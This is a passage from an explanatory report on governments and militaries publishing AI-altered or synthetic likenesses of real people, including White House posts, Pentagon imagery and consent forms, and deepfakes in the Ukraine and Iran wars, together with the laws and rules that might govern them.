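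The judge scheduled four hearings on the motions for early November. *Cities Church Protest* (Combs, 2026) reports that defence lawyers argued the charges were politically motivated and that prosecutors disagreed. On 10 November, Levy Armstrong's lawyers were still adding to the record. The indictment quotes her as saying, "The time for judgment has come." The pastor had told the grand jury that she said judgment "begins in the House of God", which he recognised as a line from the First Letter of Peter, according to *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* (Burris). A defendant can use testimony and audio recordings to dispute a quotation in court and ask a judge to take notice, but Levy Armstrong had no comparable way to make the White House account correct its altered photograph of her.

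### An old clip and a new insult

On 22 February 2026 the United States beat Canada 2–1 in overtime to win the Olympic gold medal in men's ice hockey. The White House celebrated with a 45-second TikTok video that opens with Brady Tkachuk at a press conference beside his brother Matthew. Over the song "Free Bird", Brady seems to say that the Canadians had booed the American anthem, so he had to teach "those maple syrup eating [bleeped expletive]" a lesson. The music then swells and hockey footage follows.

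The press conference was real, but it took place a year earlier, at the 4 Nations Face-Off, and Tkachuk did not make the insult there. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Video Posted By White House Of USA Men's Hockey Player Brady Tkachuk*, identified the event from the signs behind the brothers and checked the league's own recording. She also found that the YouTube account @RealQuotesAI had posted the doctored clip in February 2025, so the insult could not have referred to the Olympic final. A stranger apparently invented it, and the White House republished it in a way that made it look like a winner's comment on that day's game.

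Tkachuk answered four days later, when a reporter in Ottawa asked him about it. "It's clearly fake because it's not my voice and not my lips moving," he said. He added that he would never say those words, did not control the accounts, and couldn't do anything about it. The White House did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

He had reason to be uncomfortable, as an American who has spent his whole professional career in Canada's capital and captains the Ottawa Senators. The same week, people were claiming that he was the one who shouted "close the northern border" in a genuine recording of the U.S. team's phone call with President Trump. He denied that the voice was his, according to Fortune's *American hockey star who plays in Canada’s capital rips White House* (2026). Anyone who had believed the TikTok would have found that denial harder to accept.

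The size of the audience is unclear, because neither the fact-checkers nor the news reports on his denial give a view count. The clip did spread beyond TikTok to Instagram, where Tereszcuk found it the same day without an AI label.

### What the label left out

The TikTok post was labeled "contains AI-generated media". Tereszcuk says the White House account tagged the post. But Briceño (2026), in *TikTok shared by White House of U.S. Olympian Brady Tkachuk is AI-generated*, points out that TikTok may add that label automatically when it detects heavy AI editing. It is therefore unclear whether the White House meant to disclose anything.

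Briceño's main criticism is that the label applies to a compilation, so viewers cannot tell which part AI produced. AI could have made the picture of the press conference, Tkachuk's voice, his lip movements, the music or the hockey footage, among other elements. The label means only that AI made some part of the video, so it would still be accurate if the soundtrack were synthetic and the quotation genuine.

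Viewers can easily misjudge which parts of the video the notice covers. Someone used to AI effects in sports montages might assume the notice refers only to those and believe the quotation. A more suspicious viewer might dismiss the whole video, including the real press conference.

An AI label also does not address real footage that a publisher presents out of context. Tereszcuk says the clip of American players celebrating on the ice also came from the 2025 tournament. Even a perfect AI detector would have passed that clip, because the footage could mislead viewers about which tournament it showed without any use of AI.

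To be useful, a notice that Tkachuk never said these words needed to be on screen while he spoke in the clip. Most copies would then have kept it, including any trimmed to the insult alone. It would also have spoiled the clip, which may explain why nobody added it.

### A defendant's face and a celebrity's voice

Invented speech is usually easier to deny than an invented expression. Tkachuk could say the words were not his, and the league had a recording of what he said. Levy Armstrong had to dispute how she had looked at one moment. People who deny crying are not always believed, and few people are filmed or photographed during an arrest. Levy Armstrong had her husband's video and, by luck, the homeland security secretary's photograph.

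A quotation can do wider damage, however. The altered photograph made it look as if she had broken down but attributed no opinion to her, while the invented insult made Tkachuk seem hostile to the people he plays for at a time of tension between the United States and Canada. It made a popular athlete appear to join in the White House's taunting of Canada, though it was not quite a synthetic endorsement because it did not show him praising a leader or a policy.

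Tkachuk and Levy Armstrong were also in very unequal positions. Tkachuk is a star, and reporters came to him. He was free, and some of his teammates were guests of the president that week. Levy Armstrong was in the custody of the government that published her picture, and that government had to prove its charges against her to a jury. The video could lose Tkachuk some goodwill in Ottawa, but the photograph could affect her trial. Her case is therefore more serious, even though the video invented a quotation and the photograph did not.

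The White House gave viewers of the photograph no warning, and the one that viewers of the video got was too vague to be useful on its own. A careful viewer could still have taken the TikTok label as a reason to look for the original press conference. But this difference in labelling matters less than it might seem, because neither person had consented and clear labels would not have changed that.

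### "The memes will continue"

When CBS News asked whether the White House had altered the arrest photograph, the press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. Dorr addressed people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and added, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Abigail Jackson, another press official, mocked the criticism in a post.

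Dorr did not develop the argument, but it can be made more strongly. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians and activists in tears without being accused of forging evidence. By January 2026 the White House had posted many cartoonish AI images, so regular followers knew to expect them. A cabinet member's account had already posted the unaltered photograph, which a serious forger would not have allowed. On this view, the tears were a comment that the defiant activist had met her match. The hockey video is even easier to defend, because its absurd insult, bleep and blaring guitar song mark it as a joke. Private citizens use the same tools to ridicule the president every day, and requiring the government to explain each of its jokes would deny it the humor allowed to everyone else in American politics.

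Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, made part of this defence to Huamani, saying that people who are "terminally online" will instantly recognise the picture as a meme.

The argument is weakest on realism. Viewers can recognize a caricature by its exaggeration, but the arrest photograph has none, since people often cry when the police arrest them. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told Huamani that the picture's purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons, and that calling it a meme was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism. Henry acknowledged that older viewers might not recognize the meme and might ask their children about it because it looks real. He also counted fierce reactions as a benefit because they help a post spread. If some of the reach comes from people who think the picture is real, the White House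 cannot also claim that everyone understands it as a joke.

The joke is also hard to identify. Viewers who believe the tears are real see the government laughing at a woman who broke down. Only viewers who know that the government faked the tears could find satire in the picture, and nothing in the post indicated that it had been altered.

Unlike a newspaper cartoonist, the White House leads the executive branch that was holding Levy Armstrong, and its account also announces real arrests. Readers therefore have good reason to take its photographs as records, which makes an altered one worse. In a statement to NOTUS, the press office defended memes as a way to "effectively communicate our message" and insisted that the pictures of detained immigrants that Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered". That may well be true, but having just published a false arrest photograph,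 the office had to ask people to take its word for the genuine ones. Farid warned that such posts make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares.

Context shows viewers that some official images are fake, but it didn't do so for the arrest photograph. Two days before the arrest, Trump posted an AI image of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, with Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. Its subject was realistic enough, but anybody who followed the news knew no such landing had happened. Only the people present at the arrest knew what Levy Armstrong's face had looked like. The altered photograph appeared half an hour after the real one, under a caption that reported an actual event, and the White House called it a meme only after people complained.

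The defence is stronger for the hockey video, because its tone suggests a joke. But satire normally mocks the person it imitates, and a parody of Tkachuk would exaggerate something he is known for saying or doing. This video mocked Canadians, and it used Tkachuk because an insult from a gold medallist carries more weight than one from a press officer. He then had to return to work in Ottawa.

### What a rule for official accounts would need

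NOTUS reported that, as of January 2026, no federal law broadly governed the making and sharing of altered images of people without their consent. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, covers only intimate images. Lawsuits against the government also face obstacles, so a rule restricting what official accounts can post might do more good than a later claim for damages.

Jeremy Carrasco, the video debunker, favours wide use of the C2PA standard, which records a file's origin in its metadata. In January he expected wide adoption to take at least another year. Even then, the standard would be more useful against fakes from strangers than against these two. The White House knew, or could easily have found out, that both items were false, and an office that wants to publish a false picture can remove the metadata.

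A more direct rule would bar official accounts from publishing a realistic altered likeness of an identifiable person without that person's written consent. It would have stopped both posts. Cartoons would remain legal because nobody mistakes them for records of real events, and Vance and Rubio could have consented to the Greenland image. The rule would need an exception for visible edits that hide something without inventing anything, such as the blurring of the agent's face in the arrest photograph.

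Requiring a label instead would be easier to pass and would still allow jokes. It would have served Tkachuk reasonably well if the label had to identify the false words. It would have been a poor remedy for Levy Armstrong, because a caption reading "tears added by the White House" would have removed the deception but still left the government ridiculing someone it was about to put on trial. People in custody or under indictment need a flat ban with no exception for consent, because a defendant hoping for leniency cannot freely refuse.

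Enforcement is the hard part. If the president sets the rule, the communications office will be policing itself, and Dorr's reply suggests it would do so poorly. Congress could instead give someone outside the White House the power to order a correction on the same account within a day. The deadline matters because Levy Armstrong was still in jail during most of the argument about the altered photograph.

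## United States military messaging: invented soldiers and undisclosed veterans

There is no public record of a US armed service or Pentagon office publishing a synthetic likeness of a named veteran, living or dead, or using AI to make one appear to support a policy. An official video of that kind would probably have attracted attention. The public record is less reliable for covert work abroad, where the military does not put its name on what it publishes.

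The closest American counterparts are in museums. Visitors to the National WWII Museum in New Orleans can talk to on-screen copies of veterans. One is Woody Williams, the last surviving Medal of Honor recipient from that war, who died before the exhibit opened, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Museum Lets Visitors Talk to A.I. Copies*. The answers were recorded in advance. One participant was asked nearly 1,000 questions, and the AI only picks the clip that best fits a visitor's question, according to The Day's *A museum in New Orleans is using AI to let visitors chat*. The AI may pick the wrong clip, but it does not generate new answers.

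The Pentagon has come close to synthetic endorsement in other ways. In 2025 one of its accounts posted pictures of soldiers who did not exist, and in 2026 reporters found that the Pentagon had given government positions to veterans who were publicly praising its leadership.

### Invented recruits on an official account

The invented soldiers first appeared on television in 2025, when the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, was a guest of Matt Gaetz on the pro-Trump channel One America News (OAN). She said the number of women recruits had risen from about 16,000 to more than 24,000 in a year. As she spoke, the programme showed four AI-generated images of women in combat fatigues, with small watermarks from Elon Musk's Grok in the corners, as Reilly reported in *A Trump-favored MAGA network praised an increase in women soldiers*.

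The next morning the Pentagon's Rapid Response account on X posted the clip, according to Mediaite's *Defense Department Posts Video Littered With AI-Generated Images*. A spokesperson told CNN that the department had not supplied the pictures. Gaetz said the same when he apologised on air that evening, "The DOD didn't give us these images; Grok did." OAN said the pictures had violated its policies.

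The Pentagon published the images but did not make them, and anyone who checked the corners of the clip before publication could have seen the watermarks. It also did not need the images, since it runs its own system for distributing photographs of its personnel. The recruitment figures needed better support. The Pentagon had not officially released detailed data, and Wilson put the increase at "nearly 7,000" when her rounded totals imply about 8,000.

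The clip resembles a synthetic endorsement in that apparent soldiers support a claim about how attractive the forces have become under President Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. But no real woman's face is known to appear in it. It misled viewers and was a small slight to the thousands of women who had enlisted and could have been shown instead.

Unofficial accounts also post videos of invented American soldiers. In June 2025 the National Guard disowned videos of a soldier whose name tape read "Bob" and who ate a burrito through a mask in one clip (*Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos*, 2025). PolitiFact has since described dubious accounts that post videos of people in uniform. Some of these accounts were created around the start of the Iran war. The public will take such warnings less seriously if an official account also posts invented soldiers.

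### Influence operations abroad

US Special Operations Command keeps a list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”*, reports that the list includes AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. According to the document, people cannot keep up with the internet, but a purpose-built program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that humans oversee all such tools and that the command's operations do not target the American public.

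The aim, as with a synthetic endorsement, is to win over an audience with messages that AI helped to make. But the wish list does not show that the command has deployed anything, and a contractor could meet it without copying anyone's face or voice. If the command did use a real person's likeness, that person might never learn whom to complain to. Lessard's assurance about oversight concerns who approves a message inside the military, and does not cover whether the foreign audience will know where the message came from.

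Law and policy generally bar the military from aiming propaganda at Americans, though Biddle points out that this is hard to ensure online. A video of an American veteran made for foreign viewers could reach his neighbours the same day.

*Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes another Pentagon plan, for AI personalities that mimic the habits of phone users. They are aimed at enemy software that looks for patterns in phone traffic, so they don't need anybody's face or opinions and are less like synthetic likenesses than the word "personalities" suggests.

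### One uniform and two dead soldiers

The closest a US military service is known to have come to making a synthetic likeness of a named dead soldier was in 2008, with ordinary photo-editing software. That September, the Army at Fort Stewart, Georgia, released portraits of two soldiers who had died in Iraq. Bob Owen, a newspaper photographer in Texas, noticed that the portraits were identical except for the face, name and rank. Even the camouflage patterns matched, as McGinley reported in *Army Alters Photographs, Issues Them To AP* (2008). Somebody had evidently put different faces on the same uniformed body. The Associated Press (AP), which had distributed the portraits, withdrew them.

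Army spokeswoman Colonel Cathy Abbott explained the picture of one of the men, Staff Sergeant Darris Dawson, by saying that his unit had no official photograph of him and wanted one for a memorial service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military altered photo*. Mourners who had known Dawson probably would not have minded whose uniform it showed. The problem was that the Army also sent the picture to newspapers, which print such portraits as records. The picture was still a much milder invention than the South Korean recreations, because it did not attribute any words or opinions to Dawson.

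Two months later AP found that the Army had distributed an altered picture of General Ann Dunwoody, the first woman to become a four-star general. The original showed her at a desk with three stars on her uniform, but the altered version put her in fatigues in front of an American flag, with no rank visible. AP stopped using all Defense Department photographs. Abbott said the Army had not misrepresented her because "the image is still clearly Gen. Dunwoody". AP lifted its ban a week later, after the Pentagon promised to avoid sending altered images to the news media, according to McGinley (2008), in *AP Lifts Military Photo Ban*.

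Abbott holds that a picture is honest if it shows the right person. By that standard, the White House's photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears would count as honest, because it clearly showed her.

The Pentagon's ban on altering official imagery is stricter. It dates from the 1990s, when Department of Defense officials worried that digital editing would undermine trust in their pictures. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Visual Information (VI)* (2011), replaced the version in force during the AP dispute. It forbids staff to add, remove or change photographic details such as people, equipment and scenery. Staff therefore may not give a general a new background, even if the likeness is good. They may correct contrast and colour balance. They may also crop a picture or mask part of it for reasons such as privacy, if the caption discloses the change.

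The ban has an exception for education, recruiting and training, where staff may use animation, montage and special effects for dramatic purposes. The result must not misrepresent the subject, it must be obvious that it does not accurately show a real event, and the caption must describe the change. A recruiting film could therefore show a real pilot flying through a simulated storm, but on any fair reading it could not show her urging people to enlist if she had never done so.

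### The 2025 rules on generative AI

In July 2025 the Pentagon added rules specifically for AI. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires staff to cite any use of generative AI in official pictures and video and to label photorealistic results as photo illustrations.

Staff must rework a picture, even a labeled one, if people might mistake it for a photograph once another user has removed the label and metadata. This rule addresses the problem Brady Tkachuk faced when an insult invented for him spread to Instagram without TikTok's AI notice.

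The test would probably rule out a realistic AI video of a named veteran even if he had agreed to it. The South Korean ministry's film of Major Park would probably also fail, because a viewer who saw an unlabelled clip might not know he was dead. An obviously animated figure reading a veteran's real letter could pass. The altered arrest photograph would certainly have failed, but these rules apply to the Defense Department, not the White House press office.

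The test covers visual material, so a cloned voice in a radio appeal would come under the general rules on generative AI, which are less protective. Those rules require a notice when AI has created content central to the product. They also suggest, but do not always require, that reviewers check that statements are accurately attributed to a person.

The rule on reposts would not have done much about the OAN clip, because it only requires staff to keep any AI notice that the original carried. They have no specific duty to look for AI in material without one. The department's general policy of protecting its credibility ought to cover such cases, but a social media team rushing to post a flattering interview is more likely to follow a concrete instruction to check the pictures than that policy.

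The rules also apply only to public affairs work, which leaves out most of what Special Operations Command has in mind. They do not specifically require the consent of the person shown, and they provide no procedure for that person to complain. Their purpose is to keep official information credible, which will often protect the person shown too. But a truthfully labeled image could preserve the department's credibility and still link a sergeant to a cause she dislikes.

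### What a release covers

Other documents therefore cover a service member's consent, and some are extremely broad. A sample of the Department of Defense's *General Talent Release* (2000) lets the government "simulate" and "dub" the voice of anyone who appears in one of its productions. The government may use the material for any purpose, forever. The signer gets no payment and gives up any legal claim arising from taking part.

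The drafters in 2000 were presumably thinking of replacing a fluffed line. A government lawyer could now argue that a voice clone simulates a voice, and that "any purpose whatsoever" includes a speech the person never gave. The signer's best answer is that the form covers material made in connection with one named production, so it does not license a new script 20 years later. That reading seems more sensible, but a soldier should not have to rely on it. The form needs a sentence that excludes new AI-generated speech unless the signer approves the script.

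The Department of the Navy's *Media and Publicity Release*, a form from its training command, irrevocably allows the Navy to alter a person's image and voice for any non-commercial, non-profit or educational use, without showing them the result. Civilians who attend a Pentagon orientation conference get a narrower form, the Department of Defense's *Informed Consent of Joint Civilian Orientation Conference (JCOC) Participant*, which covers recordings made in connection with the conference, for public affairs and news on official websites and accounts. The guests, who could decline with little consequence, give up less than the trainees.

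Other service members may never have signed a release, and it is unclear whether troops must sign one for photographs taken during ordinary duty. According to the Department of Defense's older *Guidelines for Using DoD Imagery*, the department's pictures come to outside users without talent releases.

The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, also warns those users about the rights of the people shown. Under its *Public Use Notice of Limitations*, posting a picture does not waive anyone's publicity or privacy rights. For example, a truck company can't treat the free download of a sergeant's portrait as her permission to animate her praising its pickups. Some states separately restrict the use of dead soldiers' names and images. But the notice is addressed to outsiders and does not settle what the department itself may do with the sergeant's likeness.

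### How free a subordinate's consent is

Under the talent release, the signer grants these rights "freely". A private who receives the form from his commander may not feel free to refuse, because the commander can affect his duties, evaluations and leave. Even without a threat, he may sign because he suspects that refusing will mark him as difficult.

The military could fairly answer that service involves many things people would not choose, and that appearing in photographs is a minor one. This argument is more persuasive for a picture of a mechanic repairing an engine than for an endorsement of the defense secretary attributed to her, because her job requires her to repair engines but not to have an opinion about the secretary.

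An episode at the Army War College in Pennsylvania suggests how strong the pressure can be. In May 2026, members of a Pentagon task force that Hegseth had set up to remove "woke" ideology from such colleges asked students and professors about the performance of leaders, including Hegseth. Some students were unsure how candid to be and whether the wrong answer would have consequences. The account comes from one anonymous source in *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But if officers at a war college hesitate to say what they think of the secretary, a recruit's signature on a form is poor evidence of support for him.

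Consent would mean more if someone outside the chain of command asked for it, showed the person the finished script and did not tell the commander who refused. It should also lapse when the person leaves the service. Calling for volunteers also helps, because soldiers can decline by not responding instead of having to refuse someone. The Army calls for volunteers for its Creative Reserve, a pilot scheme for service members who already make social media content, according to AFCEA's *Army Kicks Off Creative Reserve Pilot Program*.

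### Veterans with undisclosed Pentagon posts

The task force that visited the War College included three retired colonels with large followings on X. In August 2026 the Post reported that they had held government jobs that neither they nor the Pentagon had disclosed. Rob Maness had more than 135,000 followers, Kurt Schlichter nearly 620,000, and Thomas Anderson, who writes as "Cynical Publius", more than 323,000. Pentagon records listed all three with civilian government email addresses in the office of the undersecretary for personnel, although Anderson's listing had disappeared by the time the story came out.

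Maness and Schlichter went on praising Hegseth in public. In an article about officer training, Maness wrote that "Secretary Hegseth's outrage is justified". He also defended one of Hegseth's policies in a letter the Post printed, where he described himself only as a retired Air Force officer. Schlichter told his followers that they were lucky to have Hegseth. Neither man responded to the Post, and a Pentagon spokesman would not say what their roles were or whether they drew a salary.

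Anderson responded to the story on social media, saying that the Pentagon had asked him to join the task force because of an article he published in February about reforming the war colleges. He said that his appointment had run until 26 July, that his work was "exclusively limited" to the task force, and that no government source had ever paid him for anything he wrote. He had argued earlier that people in such posts may legally continue their private activities, and that the sensitivity of the work often prevents them from revealing their status.

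If Anderson was appointed because of opinions he already held, as he says, he did not adopt them in exchange for the appointment. No published evidence contradicts his denial that he was paid to post. But the objection to secrecy applies even if he was not paid, because readers would judge a column about Hegseth differently if they knew its author worked for him, however sincere the author was.

A review of college teaching also had no obvious need for secrecy. In May the Pentagon had announced that the journalist Jerry Dunleavy was helping with its review of the fall of Afghanistan. Another influencer, Jennica Pounds, acknowledged her Pentagon position in August, after a public quarrel with a State Department official.

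The three colonels published their own opinions under their own names or a chosen pen name. They consented to all of it and nothing about them was synthetic, so only their readers have a grievance. Their case resembles a synthetic endorsement because they appeared to be independent. "Alisha", the Synthesia avatar who praised Burkina Faso's junta, also seemed to be an outside admirer, but the actor whose face was used had not written the script.

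### The covert-propaganda rule

Older American law addresses hidden government sponsorship. Every year since 1951, Congress has forbidden agencies to spend public money on "publicity or propaganda", according to *Prepackaged News Stories* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

GAO applied the ban in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2005), a decision about videos that the White House drug-control office had made in the style of television news. The videos reached more than 22 million households. The office did not tell viewers that it had produced the stories in which it appeared, and GAO called this covert propaganda. beSpacific's *Controversy Surrounds Government Sponsored News* quotes the passage.

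Viewers must know the source of an agency's material, as GAO's *Video News Releases* makes clear. This rule applies even if the material is harmless or the agency has identified itself to the broadcaster. The same reasoning counts against relying on a hidden watermark to disclose a synthetic likeness.

GAO's ruling on the commentator Armstrong Williams is closer to the case of the three colonels. The Education Department had hired Williams to speak regularly about the No Child Left Behind Act without making sure his audience knew of the department's role. GAO found that this too broke the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAO Faults Faked Reports*.

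The Education Department case differs because the department had a contract for the commentary. To apply the same ruling to the colonels, an investigator would need evidence that public money supported their posts, such as a job description that included posting or a request from the press office during paid hours. An official email address does not show that. If Anderson's account is accurate, the rule does not apply to his writing.

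The executive branch has also disputed GAO's authority. In March 2005, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told agencies in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* that GAO's contrary opinion did not bind them. However, the memo concerned informational videos, and an agency would struggle to describe secretly sponsored praise of its own secretary as informational.

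The ban on covert propaganda would do little to help the family of a veteran recreated with AI. If the Pentagon gave television stations an AI video of a dead sergeant praising a new deployment and concealed its role, GAO would have good grounds to call the video covert propaganda. But if the Pentagon posted the same video, with its invented words, on its official account, it would satisfy the rule because viewers would know who had published it.

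## False speeches and edited portraits in the wars over Ukraine and Iran

Unlike the American military record, the wars over Ukraine and Iran include synthetic likenesses of named people that could change what soldiers and governments do. In 2022 a faked speech showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukraine's army to surrender. In 2026 Iranian media introduced a new Supreme Leader with an apparently AI-edited portrait. Russian units have also published videos of soldiers raising flags over towns they had not taken, though nobody has shown that the videos depict real people.

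### An enemy made to surrender

A fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their weapons emerged on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Hackers also put a caption about his supposed surrender on the broadcast of the news channel Ukraine 24. Fortune (2022) reported that the video failed to fool soldiers, whose government had already warned them about such fakes. Zelensky responded the same day with a genuine video.

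Fortune blamed the poor quality on a lack of skill. It guessed that only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake, and people who can break into a broadcaster's systems do not necessarily have that skill. The lack of skill no longer offers protection, because ready-made software can now lip-sync old footage. The advance warning would still work, since a soldier who expects a false surrender order will check with his officers however good the video looks.

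Later fakes have used less prominent people. In one, the Ukrainian official Rostyslav Shurma seemed to favour ending the war on Russia's terms. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, noted that his expressions did not match his voice and that he repeatedly used Russian phrases while speaking Ukrainian. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI videos in which two members of Ukraine's parliament appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, put their reach at about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

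The lawmakers' videos are synthetic endorsements, but a legislator cannot order an army to stop fighting, so the clips could only influence public opinion. They may still be easier to believe than the Zelensky video, because his opposition to surrender was well known in March 2022, while few voters know what a particular member of parliament thinks about negotiations. A legislator's denial also reaches fewer people than a president's.

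The view count is modest for a country at war. One person may account for several views, and many followers of pro-Kremlin channels presumably agree with them already. There is also little evidence of who made the videos or whether a Russian agency paid for them. The channels' politics show only which side the distributors take. gen-ai.news reports no contract, technical trace or common origin that would link the videos to the state, and it does not name the two lawmakers.

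There is slightly more evidence about a wave of TikTok videos that seemed to show Ukrainian troops surrendering in large numbers near the city of Pokrovsk. According to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers surrendering*, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, found that most of the videos had captions in foreign languages and that the accounts showed signs of a coordinated network. The center's findings do not identify an organiser.

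A Kremlin-affiliated military blogger went further and accused Russian state media of using AI to generate videos of Ukrainians surrendering, according to Ukrinform's *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'*. The blogger had no obvious reason to invent a charge against their own side, but this is one person's accusation. Neither report identifies a real soldier among the men in the videos.

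### A leader whom nobody had seen

Mojtaba Khamenei became Iran's Supreme Leader in March 2026, after airstrikes killed his father. Five days later he had not appeared in public, and the authorities had released no verified new picture of him. Iranian media widely published a portrait, which also appeared on a new X account in his name. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify, reported that Google's SynthID detector had found a watermark in the portrait. He also found what seemed to be the original, a photograph several years old of Khamenei among other people at a pro-government rally. Somebody had apparently used AI to remove the other people and the background, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports*.

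If Sardarizadeh is right, the face is Khamenei's own, with the kind of retouching any portrait studio might do. The older photograph revealed the changes, just as Kristi Noem's picture revealed that the tears on Nekima Levy Armstrong's face had been added.

The portrait misled people mainly about its date, because a clean picture published in the week a man takes office looks new. Iranians had good reason to want a recent picture, because sources inside the country said the strikes had left Khamenei with a fractured foot, a bruised eye and cuts to his face. A photograph taken years earlier could not show whether that was true. State television called him the "Jaanbaz of Ramadan", which NDTV translates as "Warrior of Ramadan". Iranians commonly use "jaanbaz" for a wounded veteran, so the title cannot have calmed speculation about his injuries.

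Nobody has identified the editor. Data attached to the X account reportedly placed it in the Netherlands, which might mean that a supporter abroad runs it or that its connection was routed through that country.

A month later, on 7 April, an X user posted a video of Khamenei walking into a military operations room and claimed that Iran had published it. Payne (2026), in *Official Iranian Accounts Did NOT Publish Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei*, found no evidence that any official account, or any account close to the government, had posted it. The face was blurred, the lighting looked unnatural, and there were glitches between frames. A commercial detector gave a 71.1% likelihood of AI generation, which is weak evidence on its own. The lack of news coverage is better evidence, since media worldwide would have reported official footage of him entering a war room. Grouping this video with the earlier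 item would mean accusing Tehran of inventing a public appearance by its leader, which the evidence does not support.

A government in Iran's position would find it very hard to prove that its leader was alive. A public appearance would settle the question, but it might get him killed. Any footage has to come from the people around him, who would have the strongest motive to fake it if he were dead or unconscious. Showing him with that day's newspaper no longer helps, because an image model can put any newspaper in anyone's hands, and voice cloning can produce comments on that morning's news. An original file with its full metadata would be more convincing, but it might reveal where he was.

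Assurances from officials are weak evidence. Yousef Pezeshkian, the Iranian president's son and a government adviser, wrote that friends with connections had told him Khamenei was "safe and sound", but this was hearsay from within the administration whose word people were doubting.

A meeting with someone the government does not control would be much better evidence that the leader is alive. A foreign envoy could talk to him in person, ask unexpected questions and describe his condition afterwards without revealing where they met. Some people would still dismiss genuine footage of the meeting as fake, but a government that wants people to believe its leader is alive should at least publish unedited, dated pictures. Tidying the background of an old photograph gained Iran very little, and doubters could cite the watermark.

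A healthy leader can consent to his own portrait, but if he is incapacitated, the officials who would need his permission are the ones who may be hiding his condition.

### Soldiers added to captured towns

Russian units and their supporters have used AI on pictures of their own side. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, counted at least 35 videos suspected of using AI this way between 1 June and 30 August 2026. There were eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August.

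The makers appear to start with real footage of a town near the front and use a video model to add a soldier with a Russian flag. They mix the result with authentic clips, and they pan, zoom and cut so that the added figure is visible only briefly. Analysts normally check such videos by matching the buildings and roads to a map. These videos pass that check because the town is real, and some bloggers even supply the map. The errors are in the added soldiers and flags. In a video set outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, an improbably large soldier raises a flag and then vanishes. In another, the flag melts into a roof. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of the videos with high confidence, so the judgment that the others are fake probably relies on visual inspection by trained analysts.

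Attribution is much stronger here than for the surrender videos because official accounts published some of the material. The Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two suspected fakes. The defence ministry circulated a clip of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia, where Ukrainian troops still held their lines weeks after President Putin announced its capture. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly hangs from the pole by its opposite edge, which video compression cannot explain. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, quotes Leviev as having no doubt that the footage was fabricated.

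On 15 November, a military blogger posted a clip that credited Russia's 3rd Army Corps with an artillery strike in the city of Druzhkivka. The Institute for the Study of War cited the clip as AI-doctored, according to *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026).

According to the Institute for the Study of War, some units and bloggers make these videos on their own initiative, but the videos are used in a deliberate campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. Both can be true, because a commander who has missed a Kremlin deadline has his own reasons to fake a success, and the ministry benefits from passing it on whether or not it knows the truth. On 3 July, Putin made exaggerated claims about advances in the city of Kostyantynivka at a staged meeting with commanders. At least four suspected fake videos from the city appeared that day and the next. An aide said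 Putin stressed the city's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July.

The posts name real regiments and brigades, but none of the published accounts names a soldier shown in the videos or matches a face to a real person. BBC News Ukraine's military sources spoke of Russian units using AI to "draw" their soldiers into footage, which could mean invented figures or copies of real men. The reported models, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, can work from reference material, so a unit could have supplied a photograph of one of its own troops. But most of the figures appear only briefly and are distorted, and a video of a soldier raising a flag doesn't require a recognisable face. The figures are best treated as invented until somebody identifies one.

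The fakes can still harm real soldiers. A person familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that a false report of a capture passes from colonel to general to the General Staff, which then drafts orders as though Russian troops held the place. Those orders may require soldiers to advance from a position they never reached.

Russian commanders have reportedly punished subordinates twice. On 30 July, three days after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video appeared, a Russian source claimed that the general commanding the northern forces had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders. The defence ministry still announced the village's "liberation" a few days later, though Ukraine's general staff said the Russians were about 10 kilometres away.

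On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia. The officer had reportedly presented AI-altered videos as evidence of advances that never happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The report is unconfirmed, and the article does not name the officer or identify the videos. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War could not tell whether the dismissal, if it happened, was an isolated case or part of a wider effort against false reporting. Either way, the offence seems to have been deceiving superiors, since the defence ministry itself went on making false claims to the public.

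### Lawful ruses and unlawful perfidy

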